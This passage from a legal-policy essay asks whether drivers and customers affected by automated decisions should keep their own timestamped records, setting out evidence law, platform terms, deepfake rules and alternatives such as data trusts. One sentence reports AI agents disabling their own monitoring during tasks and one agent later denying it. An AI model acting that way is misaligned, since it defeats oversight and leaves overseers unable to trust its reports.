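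Confidentiality clauses also have limits. In the UK, no contract can stop a worker from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to a suitable person or body. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people from liability for how they obtained the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. American trade secret law protects someone who gives secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. These laws protect reporting, and give much less protection to a worker who copies a client database at home or posts internal files online. Records of the worker's own hours, pay and messages are safer, and usually more useful in a pay dispute.

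### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Platforms can restrict record-keeping through the terms that drivers accept. In its UK guidelines, last changed in April 2026, Uber bans data mining and web scraping of its app, except where the law doesn't allow such a ban. It also bans drivers from sharing a username or password with anyone. A single screenshot breaks neither rule, but a tool like FairFare, which copies a driver's history after the driver logs in through an intermediary, could break both. Uber describes the guidelines as non-contractual, but warns that ignoring them can be a material breach of the driver's agreement and lead to the driver losing access to the platform.

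The ban on asking passengers about their fare, which Binns and colleagues report, works in the same way. A driver who asks commits no crime but risks losing their account. The ban doesn't stop a passenger from volunteering the figure, and a court would have little reason to ignore a passenger's receipt just because the driver had asked for it. Drivers in the EU and the UK can also find out fares through an access request, and no contract can remove their right to make one.

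Uber accepts some recordings that help it settle disputes. In its policy for Colorado, Uber (2025) writes that drivers should be able to support a review of a closed account with audio or video recordings.

American researchers used to worry that breaking a website's terms of service was a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who uses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access". In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake profiles asked a federal court whether they could be prosecuted, and the judge held that breaking a website's terms was not enough for a crime under the act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had looked up a number plate for money. It held by six votes to three that people exceed their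 access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. Under that ruling, a driver who copies their own earnings page does not exceed their authorised access.

The Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can make part of a computer off limits. The platform can also sue for breach of contract, or close an account without going to court. The data company hiQ won a court order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking its scraping of public profiles, but a judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment in 2022.

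In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory. Their volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the commission replied that the agreement didn't require it to close the accounts. Although the volunteers had consented, Facebook objected partly because the extension also collected data about advertisers who had not consented.

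European researchers now have more protection because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data for studying risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The act would help a successor to the Ad Observatory but not a drivers' union, because the Commission has not put ride-hailing apps on its list of very large platforms. Drivers in the EU can rely on the Platform Work Directive, which forbids platforms from punishing workers for using their rights under it. The United States has no federal equivalent of either law.

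### Getting a record admitted

A party must authenticate a screenshot before using it as evidence in a US federal court. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Testimony from the person who took the screenshot is normally sufficient. If the judge finds that a reasonable jury could believe the witness, the jury decides whether to do so.

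Two rules added in 2017 let a party replace a live witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as a phone's location log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, typically where the certifier has compared the hashes of the copy and the original. A driver who kept the original file and its hash already has most of what the certifier needs. Both certificates deal only with authenticity. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that the other side can still argue that information certified under Rule 902(13) is unreliable.

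The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that their content is true, but it is often less of an obstacle than people expect. A company's own messages are not hearsay when its opponent uses them against it. And in a case like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada, the customer is arguing only that the chatbot gave the answer, not that the answer was true.

A driver's diary is harder to use, because the driver would be offering their own words as proof of their hours. The driver can use earlier entries that match their account if the platform accuses them of inventing the hours, but the Supreme Court held in *Tome v. United States* (1995) that such statements must predate the motive to lie. A timestamp can prove that the entries came first.

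EU law goes further for some timestamps. Under the eIDAS regulation, a court must presume that the time on a *qualified* timestamp is accurate and that the data has not changed since, unless the opponent proves otherwise. Only a provider that a national authority has approved and put on a public list can issue one. OpenTimestamps lacks that status, as do most free timestamping services. A court can't reject their stamps just because they are electronic or unqualified, but the person relying on one may have to explain why it is trustworthy. For a company's qualified electronic *seal*, which is a signature in the company's name, the court must presume that the data is unchanged and that it came from the company, which is what a receipt needs to show.

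Under Vermont law, courts presume that certain blockchain records are authentic. Since 2021, China's Supreme People's Court has let judges presume that data on a blockchain has not changed since it was stored there.

These rules matter less in small disputes. Arbitrators, small-claims tribunals and British employment tribunals apply looser rules of evidence, or none, and will usually consider a screenshot and decide how much weight to give it.

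### Whether AI output needs its own rule

A platform might offer its software's conclusions as evidence, such as a fraud score to prove that a driver cheated. An American expert witness who offered the same opinion would have to show under Rule 702 that the method was reliable. If an employee instead presents a printout of the score, the platform may not have to show this. A draft Rule 707, published in August 2025, would apply the expert standard to machine output offered without an expert.

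The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included the Justice Department's objections in the papers for its May meeting. The department argued that courts already accept output from medical monitors and car data recorders without a witness who can explain how the devices work internally. It also warned that people without money could be left without an expert, because the opponent can challenge the machine's reliability after the deadline for naming experts, and few litigants can afford to hire one in case that happens.

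The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which support the rule, told the committee that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated". The new version would normally require an expert, but would let judges accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. Under its note, courts would ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. A deployer with poor logs would therefore find it harder to use its AI's conclusions as evidence.

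The committee decided not to publish the redraft. In June its parent committee sent the rule back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. After an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

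Rule 707 would not have applied to most of the records in this dispute. A customer who shows what a chatbot promised isn't offering the chatbot as an expert. But the rule could apply to a union's AI-generated estimate of its members' lost pay if the union had no statistician to defend the estimate.

### How courts treat the deployer's log

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which favours whoever owns the computer. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer had operated properly. According to Computer Weekly, Parliament dropped that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the presumption.

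Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low in principle. Once the challenger raises real doubt, the party relying on the computer must prove that it was reliable, and in a criminal trial must do so beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, the evidence of a fault is usually inside the system, where the challenger can't see it. Probable Futures, an academic research project, calls the burden "unmanageable" for a defendant facing a system that even a software expert may struggle to explain. The sub-postmasters' failed challenges to Horizon support this.

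A person's own record can supply the evidence needed to rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly, if a court takes the record seriously. If a driver's log shows 40 trips and the platform's table shows 38, that is at least a reason to ask how the platform produced the table. The driver's phone is also a computer, so the presumption should cover its clock and location sensor. But the presumption does not cover tampering, and a platform will usually allege that the driver changed the record.

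In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing the rule. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The Starmer government, which launched the consultation, left office in 2026, and no response appears to have followed. The consultation covered only criminal cases, so any resulting reform might not help someone sued for a shortfall, as Lee Castleton was.

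#### When the log is gone

Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic data. If data is lost because the party didn't, and it can't be restored or replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. Severe sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost data was unfavourable or deciding the case outright, require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data, not just that it was negligent.

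Automatic deletion can lead to such a sanction. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), Google had let employees decide whether to keep internal chats that its system otherwise deleted after a day. The judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost. English judges can draw the same kind of inference, or make the party at fault pay more of the legal costs.

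Because sanctions depend on whether the lost data can be replaced, a deployer that loses its version may escape them if the affected party's own copy fills the gap. The affected party is still usually better off with the data than with an inference about what it showed. It also helps to send the deployer a written request to keep the logs as soon as a dispute looks likely, because this makes it hard for the deployer to say later that it didn't expect a claim. The duty to preserve evidence applies to both sides, so a driver who lets a messaging app delete old chats, or trades in the phone after hiring a lawyer, can face sanctions too.

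#### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to obtain a manufacturer's evidence. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

Suppose a car with driver-assistance software hits a cyclist, whose helmet camera shows that the car never slowed down. The footage doesn't prove a defect, because the human driver may have been at fault. But under the new directive, the cyclist needs only enough evidence to make the claim plausible for a court to be able to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the car was defective unless the manufacturer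 proves otherwise.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A recital extends the safety-rule presumption to products that lack legally required logging. This could matter for new cars, which in the EU must have an event data recorder. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the cyclist need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and may also ask the cyclist for evidence it needs for its defence.

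The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A family could use it to claim over a chatbot's part in a death. It doesn't cover a refused refund, an unexplained pay cut or wages lost through an unfair suspension, so it would not help the Uber drivers. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to get evidence in claims based on fault, but in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

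### Forgeries, and real records dismissed as forgeries

AI makes it easy to fabricate a chat that looks real. A record's length used to be some evidence that it was genuine, since few people would invent hundreds of pages of consistent conversation, but a language model can do this in minutes. If judges stop believing records that people keep themselves, there is little point in keeping them. A deployer could also dismiss a genuine record as fake, an advantage that lawyers call the *liar's dividend*.

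Courts have dealt with false audiovisual evidence, though not often. In September 2025 a Californian judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-fabricated video of a witness. In a Texas case that came to light in January 2026, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. This emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI made that evidence, or that a forensic examination exposed it.

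The committee's agenda papers also contain a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of the 931 judges who replied in January 2026, only 15 had seen a video, photo or recording challenged as a deepfake. Among judges who had never seen such a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one. Of the 17 who answered from experience, including two who had skipped the opening question, eight had required a showing and nine had not. The figures don't include fakes that nobody noticed. Fewer than half of the judges invited replied, and the survey didn't ask about doctored text messages, which people could fake long before generative AI.

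The evidence so far suggests that courts are unlikely to accept an unsupported claim that a record is fake. The committee cites a federal appeals court that in 2019 approved a judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easily someone can fake a text message, since nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police video. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance warns against both accepting such claims too readily and dismissing them without proper consideration.

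Rule-makers are preparing for AI-fabricated evidence. The American committee is holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve until courts need it. Under the draft, if an opponent produced enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated an item, the party offering it would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Testimony from someone who was there would ordinarily not be enough, because a sincere witness can still mistake a fake for the real thing. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned that such fakes could challenge the courts. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario has drafted rules on deepfakes for civil cases, with the text due in November 2026.

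People who keep records should plan for the draft's higher standard even though it isn't law. Guides for judges, which Thomson Reuters helped to publish, suggest asking where an item came from, who has held it since and whether anyone could have altered it. A timestamp from before the dispute shows whether the item has been altered since it was stamped, which is the period when most forgers would have a reason to alter it.

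Suppose 1,000 customers each produce a screenshot of a chatbot's promise, and 100 of the screenshots are fake. Half of the 900 honest customers had theirs timestamped on the day of the chat. Five forgers planned ahead and had a fake timestamped that day, while the other 95 made theirs after the company refused a refund. About 1% of the 455 timestamped screenshots are then fake, compared with 10% of all the screenshots and 17% of the 545 without a timestamp. If timestamping becomes common, honest people who didn't do it come under more suspicion than before.

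A timestamp helps much less against someone who planned the forgery from the start or stamped several versions. A timestamp also matters less if the deployer still has its log. Someone who fakes a chat risks being exposed by the log, and a company that denies a screenshot without producing its log gives the court reason to wonder why.

### One chat, offered three ways

On 4 March a driver asks a platform's support chatbot whether they can keep working while the company checks a new insurance certificate. The chatbot replies that the account will stay active for 14 days. On 12 March the platform suspends the account, and the driver loses £900 before it reopens. In the platform's log, the chatbot's reply says 4 days, not 14.

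| What the driver offers | Route into a US federal court | Position in an EU court | Platform's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare screenshot | The driver's testimony, under Rule 901 | No presumption, so the judge weighs it | The driver added the "1" after the suspension |
| Chat exported and timestamped on 4 March | Testimony, or a hash certificate under Rule 902(14) | Presumed date and integrity, if the timestamp is qualified | The driver added it before stamping |
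| Reply signed by the platform | Proof that the key is the platform's | Presumed origin and integrity, if the platform used a qualified seal | A thief used the key, or the promise wasn't binding |

Courts everywhere would probably admit the screenshot, but changing one digit in it takes less than a minute. The outcome would depend on whether the judge or jury trusted the driver more than the log, and an English court would start by presuming that the computer that produced the log was working properly. The driver could improve their chances by opening the chat on their phone in court, if the app still shows it, or by producing a message they sent to a colleague that week about the 14 days.

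The timestamped export prevents the platform from arguing that the driver changed the file after losing the account. Unless an outsider had also timestamped the platform's log, only the platform's version could have been altered since the suspension. The platform still has one decent argument, that a driver with an expired certificate might have wanted an excuse to keep working on 4 March and so could have had a motive to lie before the dispute began. But the driver would have had to forge a promise of 14 days without knowing when, or whether, the platform would act.

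The signed reply prevents a dispute about the number, because changing 14 to 4 would invalidate the signature. It doesn't settle whether the company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people, which is the central question in Moffatt's case.

The platform has to build the signing system, and few offer one. An emailed transcript with a DKIM signature is the closest substitute most people can get today. Getting the timestamp takes a few minutes and perhaps a small fee, and the driver has to think of it on 4 March, before anything has gone wrong. The extra work makes no difference if the platform accepts that the screenshot is genuine, as Air Canada did.

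## The argument for keeping one's own records, and the objections

Most of the records that a careful driver saves never matter, because most trips and chats don't end in a dispute. The argument that people affected by automated decisions should still keep tamper-evident records of their own has five premises:

1. A deployer's records are not enough on their own when its interests are at stake.
2. Affected people can capture the facts that matter.
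3. They can make their records trustworthy at a tolerable cost.
4. Having such records changes how disputes end or how deployers behave.
5. It is fair to leave the work to the people affected.

A driver deciding whether to save screenshots only needs the work to be worth doing, even if it is unfairly shared. Fairness matters more to a government that expects people's own records to keep deployers honest. That government also needs the rest of the argument to hold for most people.

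### Whether the deployer's records are enough

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 disputes in which people challenged AI or other algorithmic systems. The organisations often denied the harm or played it down. Cruise, a self-driving car company, sent Californian regulators a report that did not mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. A vice-president of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, accused a user of making up a complaint about its chatbot. The charity acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and further evidence.

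Cruise gave an incomplete account and the charity dismissed a true one, and neither had to alter a log to do so. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases show that deployers do such things but not how often. Even an honest deployer may hold a faulty log. Agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one agent later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

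This doesn't mean that affected people have to keep the rival record. Outside scrutiny exposed Cruise, and the most damaging evidence against the Post Office came from its supplier's own fault reports. Regulators, auditors and courts can demand data that no customer could record. In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) want privacy law to control what organisations do with data instead of giving individuals more rights to manage it. They approve of Talia Gillis and Josh Simons's proposal that institutions should justify their machine learning systems to regulators with real powers, not to the individuals concerned.

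A court orders disclosure only after someone has sued, and a regulator has to choose which companies to inspect. Audits can also miss rare problems. Suppose a platform has suspended 100,000 drivers, and its records of 500 of those cases are false. An auditor who checks 200 cases at random has a 37% chance of picking none of the false ones, and may notice nothing odd about any that do turn up. Each of the 500 drivers already suspects that something is wrong with their own case. With a driver's own record, the auditor would know where to look and could compare it with the platform's version.

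An audit may also produce nothing that an individual can use. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that a rejected applicant can't contest the rejection with a finding that the software disadvantages a group by 3%. Regulators and courts may well be enough when the deployer's log is accurate and complete and someone has a reason to examine it. They need outside records most when the log is false or has a gap that nobody inside the organisation has reported.

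### What a person can and cannot capture

People can record what a system told them, what they told it, and when. Sometimes they can also compare its decisions. According to a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an applicant who got an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The software rejected women from the age of 55 and men from 60, a rule that may have been too simple to count as AI. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. One person's two applications raised the suspicion, but Stewart credits the settlement to the EEOC's ability to examine results across many applicants.

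The applicant was lucky that a date of birth was enough to expose the rule. The facts that decide a case are often a score, how similar people were treated, or the options the software rejected, and the person may never learn any of them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged a sentence that a judge had based partly on a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could not check how the program had weighted its inputs or compare his score with those of similar defendants, and even a complete record of what the court told him would not have let him do either. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score.

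Stewart identifies three ways people use evidence to challenge a decision successfully. They check whether the system used the right facts, compare their treatment with other people's, and test how the result changes when the facts change. A person's own records are fairly good for checking facts, since a payslip can show that an income figure is wrong. Comparison usually requires records from several people, and testing usually requires access to the deployer's system.

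To provide that access, Stewart proposes *counterfactual interrogation*, a right to run altered versions of one's own case through the software without seeing its code. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for a test version of the model that made it, and could then submit up to 50 variations. In Stewart's invented example, hiring software scores a 58-year-old applicant 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing the graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The applicant could save that result and appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

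A deployer could cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and proposes surprise inspections, so the right to test would still depend on a regulator. No general law gives people this right today. Without it, people's own records work best in disputes about what the system told them or got wrong about them. They are a poor way to challenge how the system weighed undisputed facts.

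### Cost and exposure

Hashing and timestamping records costs almost nothing, but keeping them takes time. Suppose saving and stamping a shift's records takes two minutes, or eight hours a year over 240 shifts. That time is worth about £128 at the £15.98 an hour that drivers in the Oxford study averaged. If a typical dispute is worth £900, the records pay for themselves only if they turn a loss into a win about once every seven years. An app that did the same work in the background after an hour's setup would need to turn a loss into a win only about once in 56 years.

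Automatic records come out best in the calculation, but they also collect the most information. A driver's full location log and saved messages reveal where passengers live and what colleagues said in confidence. Anyone who steals or shares the phone may be able to read them. An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand them. In the main types of civil claim in England, parties normally have to disclose documents that harm their own case as well as those that help it. American courts let each side request any relevant material that is not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate.

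A driver who sues for unpaid waiting time might have to hand over a location log showing that they spent some of that time at home or on a job for a rival app. The court would reach a more accurate result, but the driver would be worse off for having kept the log. Someone who discusses their health with a chatbot has even more to lose, because a full transcript kept to prove one bad answer would contain everything else they wrote.

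A driver can reduce the risk by recording less. A log of trip numbers, times and fees would support most pay claims without naming a passenger or giving an address. The driver can encrypt the files and send outsiders only hashes. Setting a deletion date in advance helps, because deleting records after a dispute begins can lead to sanctions. Notes made for a lawyer may also be privileged, which usually means the other side can't see them.

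Narrow records prove less. A table of fees can't disprove an accusation that the driver took a detour, and an opponent may suspect that a short log omits something. However, the driver gives away little by recording their location during trips, because the platform already has it. The additional privacy risk comes from data the platform doesn't have, such as time spent at home, and the driver usually has no need to record it.

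### Whether records change outcomes

Stewart's study covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who gained access to evidence about the system won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 cases (93%). Those without access succeeded in one of 11. In four of the failures, the organisation had explained its decision in detail, but the challenger could not check the explanation.

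Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers turn away clients who can't prove their case, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart's method of classifying cases probably widened the gap too, because challengers in borderline cases counted as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway. Most important for this argument, "access" mainly meant access to the deployer's inputs, outputs or logic. The study is weak support for making one's own record, and somewhat better support for obtaining the deployer's.

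#### Evidence without an enforcer

The law may not recognise the claim that a person's records support. Stewart lists six failed lawsuits against online platforms and attributes the failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Stewart also treats these challengers as having had full access to evidence, which is doubtful because courts dismissed the suits early, usually before the parties would have exchanged any. Even so, the challengers' own records could not have overcome this immunity.

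Even a court victory may change little. In a case that Pi and colleagues followed, Idaho used a non-AI formula to set care budgets for disabled people, and claimed that it was a trade secret. The people affected then argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement. Fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho had still not fully introduced the replacement. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has avoided paying most of its European fines by arguing that it has no presence there. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting wider changes to the algorithm that allocated home care, so a person with good records may win relief without changing the system.

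In *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a route to accountability, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that being able to see a system does not mean being able to govern it.

Some deployers give way without being ordered to. In 2020 the UK government withdrew an algorithm that had set school exam grades, and Stanford University faced protests over the one it used to allocate Covid vaccines. Pi and colleagues found that both disputes ended within the year. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative. Pi and colleagues conclude that tracing harm to a particular decision matters most early in a dispute, and that the power to enforce matters most after a victory. People's own records can help trace the harm, but they do not provide the power to enforce. Such records are also not always necessary, since California reversed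 mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry.

#### Accountability capture

Records could also change what deployers do before anyone complains. Philip Agre used the word *capture* for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues extend the idea to records that organisations keep so that others can hold them to account. They use *accountability capture* to describe how the need to produce a record changes the activity it records.

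Take a platform that has to show that a person reviews each suspension. It would go through Agre's five stages:

1. **Analysis:** the platform decides what a review consists of, such as opening the file, reading the driver's message and choosing a reason.
2. **Articulation:** it defines the order in which these steps can happen.
3. **Imposition:** it makes reviewers follow that order.
4. **Instrumentation:** software logs each click, and reviewers begin to work with the log in mind.
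5. **Elaboration:** managers study the logs, compare reviewers and adjust the process.

Reviewers may become more careful because they know someone could check. They may also learn which clicks produce an acceptable log and make them without reading the message. Chappidi and colleagues give an example from offices that track attendance, where some employees swipe in, have a coffee and leave. Amazon responded by requiring a stay of at least two hours.

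Their survey of 100 practitioners found both effects. Of the 58 who agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more thorough, while others described staff as depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. A rule meant to hold a company to account can therefore become a way to watch its workers, who may themselves be the people its AI decisions affect.

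The survey covered records that organisations keep themselves. Records kept by outsiders would probably have similar effects, but the survey didn't test this. A platform that knew drivers were saving every chat might train its support staff better. Or it might leave drivers with little of substance to record, by restricting staff to stock phrases, moving awkward conversations to the phone, or stopping its chatbot from answering questions about suspensions.

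Outsiders' records are harder to evade for errors in pay, and a few record-keepers could protect many others. Suppose one driver in ten logs every fee, and a platform secretly underpays 50 drivers chosen at random. The chance that none of the 50 keeps a log is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This protection disappears if the platform can tell who keeps records, perhaps from who has made access requests, and underpays only the other drivers. It also depends on someone acting on what the logs show.

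### Who should do the work

The best reason to leave record-keeping to affected people is that nobody else can do all of it. Only a driver, for example, can independently record what appeared on their screen. People also already keep bank statements and shop receipts, and claimants normally have to prove their claims.

Critics of data protection law have long attacked a similar idea, *privacy self-management*, which gives people rights over their data and leaves them to manage it. Solove criticised this approach in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) and describes the result in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* as "an endless burden of chores". Hundreds or thousands of organisations may hold data about one person, and they keep collecting more. Nobody has the time to check them all or the knowledge to judge the risks.

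When people are responsible for protecting themselves, failure looks like their own fault. Solove writes that some commentators take people's failure to use their rights as proof that they don't care about privacy. Solove and Hartzog cite research that found people often blame themselves when organisations use their data in ways they didn't expect or want. Expecting people to keep their own records could have the same effect. A company could answer a complaint by asking why the customer hadn't saved the chat, much as Australia's welfare agency demanded payslips from years before.

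Corren argues that regulators should count the burden that consent requests place on individuals, as they already count the burden of rules on firms. The same argument applies to record-keeping. If all of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers spent eight hours a year on it, they would do 800,000 hours of unpaid work, worth about £12.8 million at the hourly rate used above. The company could sign the same records automatically for a tiny fraction of that cost.

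The benefits would probably be uneven too. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal government records, but businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests, according to the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. People with spare time, a good phone and a lawyer could keep timestamped logs most easily. A driver who works 60 hours a week, or who struggles with English, may need the evidence more and be less likely to have it.

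Record-keeping is easier to defend than privacy self-management in one respect. A driver deals with one or two platforms, not thousands of organisations, and can save an offer without predicting how companies will use data in ten years. Better tools could therefore remove most of the difficulty of keeping records. *The Myth of Individual Control* (Kröger, Lutz and Ullrich) argues that easier tools can't fix privacy self-management, because its basic assumptions are wrong. That objection applies less to the driver than to a consumer who talks to dozens of chatbots a year and can't tell which conversation will matter.

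The unfairness is a reason not to base policy on people's own records, but a driver needn't stop keeping them on that account while the policy is bad.

#### Shifting the burden of proof

Legislators could reduce the work of keeping one's own records, without taking over the records, by changing what happens when evidence is missing. Stewart would require deployers to keep logs for three years and would shift the burden of proof onto a deployer that can't produce them. Suppose a customer claims that a chatbot promised a refund, and the company no longer has the conversation. The court would then accept the customer's account unless the company could disprove it, which would give the company a financial reason to keep the log.

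The customer would still need some evidence that the conversation took place, or anyone could invent one. A confirmation email or an entry in the browser's history might be enough, and either is much easier to provide than a full timestamped transcript. But the rule helps only when the log is missing. If the deployer produced a false log, the customer would need their own record of what the chatbot wrote. The rule would also encourage companies to log more, including about their staff.

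### Comparing the alternatives

A *data trust* is one of four other arrangements that could serve some of the same purposes as keeping one's own records. It is an organisation, such as a union or a non-profit, that holds many people's records and manages them in their interests.

| Arrangement | Check on a dishonest deployer | Hidden facts, such as scores | Cost and exposure | Route to a remedy | Who does the work |
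|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own records | Good for what the person saw | Rarely | Some time, and private data on a phone | The person must complain or sue | Affected party |
| Mandatory signed receipts | Stops later changes, but not false statements | Only if the law requires them | Low, since people hold only their own | The same, with less to argue about | Deployer |
| Independent log | Stops later changes, and can reveal gaps | Yes, if the deployer must submit them | High, since one body may hold everyone's data | Good if the body must report problems | Deployer and log keeper |
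| Data trust | Good where members' records overlap | Some, through comparison and access requests | Shared, but a leak exposes many people | Better, since it can fund a case | Union or non-profit |
| Stronger regulator | Good if it inspects the systems itself | Yes | Public money | Fines and orders, but seldom compensation | Regulator |

#### Mandatory signed receipts

A law could require deployers to sign every offer, suspension notice and chatbot answer, and to send the person a copy without waiting for a request. American medicine offers some evidence for automatic delivery. Solove describes a study in which patients received their doctors' notes automatically. Almost 80% of the patients said the notes helped them follow their treatment, and none of the doctors chose to stop sharing them afterwards. Another study found that more than half of providers failed to meet the basic legal requirements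 when patients had to ask for their records. The notes were not signed and had nothing to do with automated decisions, but having to ask for records was a similar barrier.

Receipts suit customers best, because someone who deals with a company once is unlikely to have prepared for a dispute. They also suit workers whose complaint is about a stated fee or promise, but they are little help to a driver whose suspension notice gives a false reason.

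#### Logs held by an independent third party

Under this arrangement, the deployer sends an outside body a record of each decision at the time it is made. The body needs readable records, not just hashes, to search for errors and find the people affected, but a single leak could then expose everyone. The deployer also shouldn't choose or pay the body directly, because that would give the body a reason to overlook problems.

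Public agencies could start by setting record-keeping terms for their own suppliers. The Knight Institute's essay cites a study of 157 uses of AI in the US federal government, nearly half of which involved commercial vendors. Freedom of information law often doesn't cover the vendors' records, so the essay proposes making data sharing a condition of their contracts. A contract could also require a log kept by an outside party. People who apply for benefits would gain most, because they see little of how the software assessed them and can't take their case to a competitor.

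#### Data trusts

A trust suits workers who are affected by the same organisation's AI and have a union or campaign group to join. It can pay for one tool and one lawyer for all its members, so they don't have to manage alone. It can also compare their records, although those who volunteer may not be typical.

Platforms can obstruct a trust. Worker Info Exchange (2022) told European data protection regulators that most platforms refused its method of checking members' identities. After the organisation made requests on workers' behalf, Uber contacted the workers directly, which the organisation considered intimidating. Some platforms accepted requests only through their apps, where they could delete the correspondence and so remove the worker's proof of having asked. Worker Info Exchange's account is not neutral, but it later obtained the data for the Oxford study, which suggests that a determined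 organisation can succeed where a driver alone might give up.

#### Stronger regulators

Regulators are best placed to deal with harm that affects many people slightly, because few of those people would think it worth a lawsuit. Solove suggests that outside auditors check the accuracy of records in industries such as credit reporting, so that people don't have to be unpaid proofreaders. A regulator can also inspect scores and internal messages without waiting for a complaint. But regulators have limited capacity and may take years to reach a particular company, so a driver who has lost £900 is likely to get more from a receipt and a small claim.

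#### Third parties

The argument for keeping one's own records is hardest to make for people who never knowingly dealt with the system. Police in Detroit arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect. Before the arrest, she had nothing from the system to photograph or save. Her phone's location history might have helped to show that she was elsewhere, but it couldn't show which image the police had searched with or how many other faces the software had suggested. According to Pi and colleagues, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and not the technology. Testing that explanation requires the record of the search.

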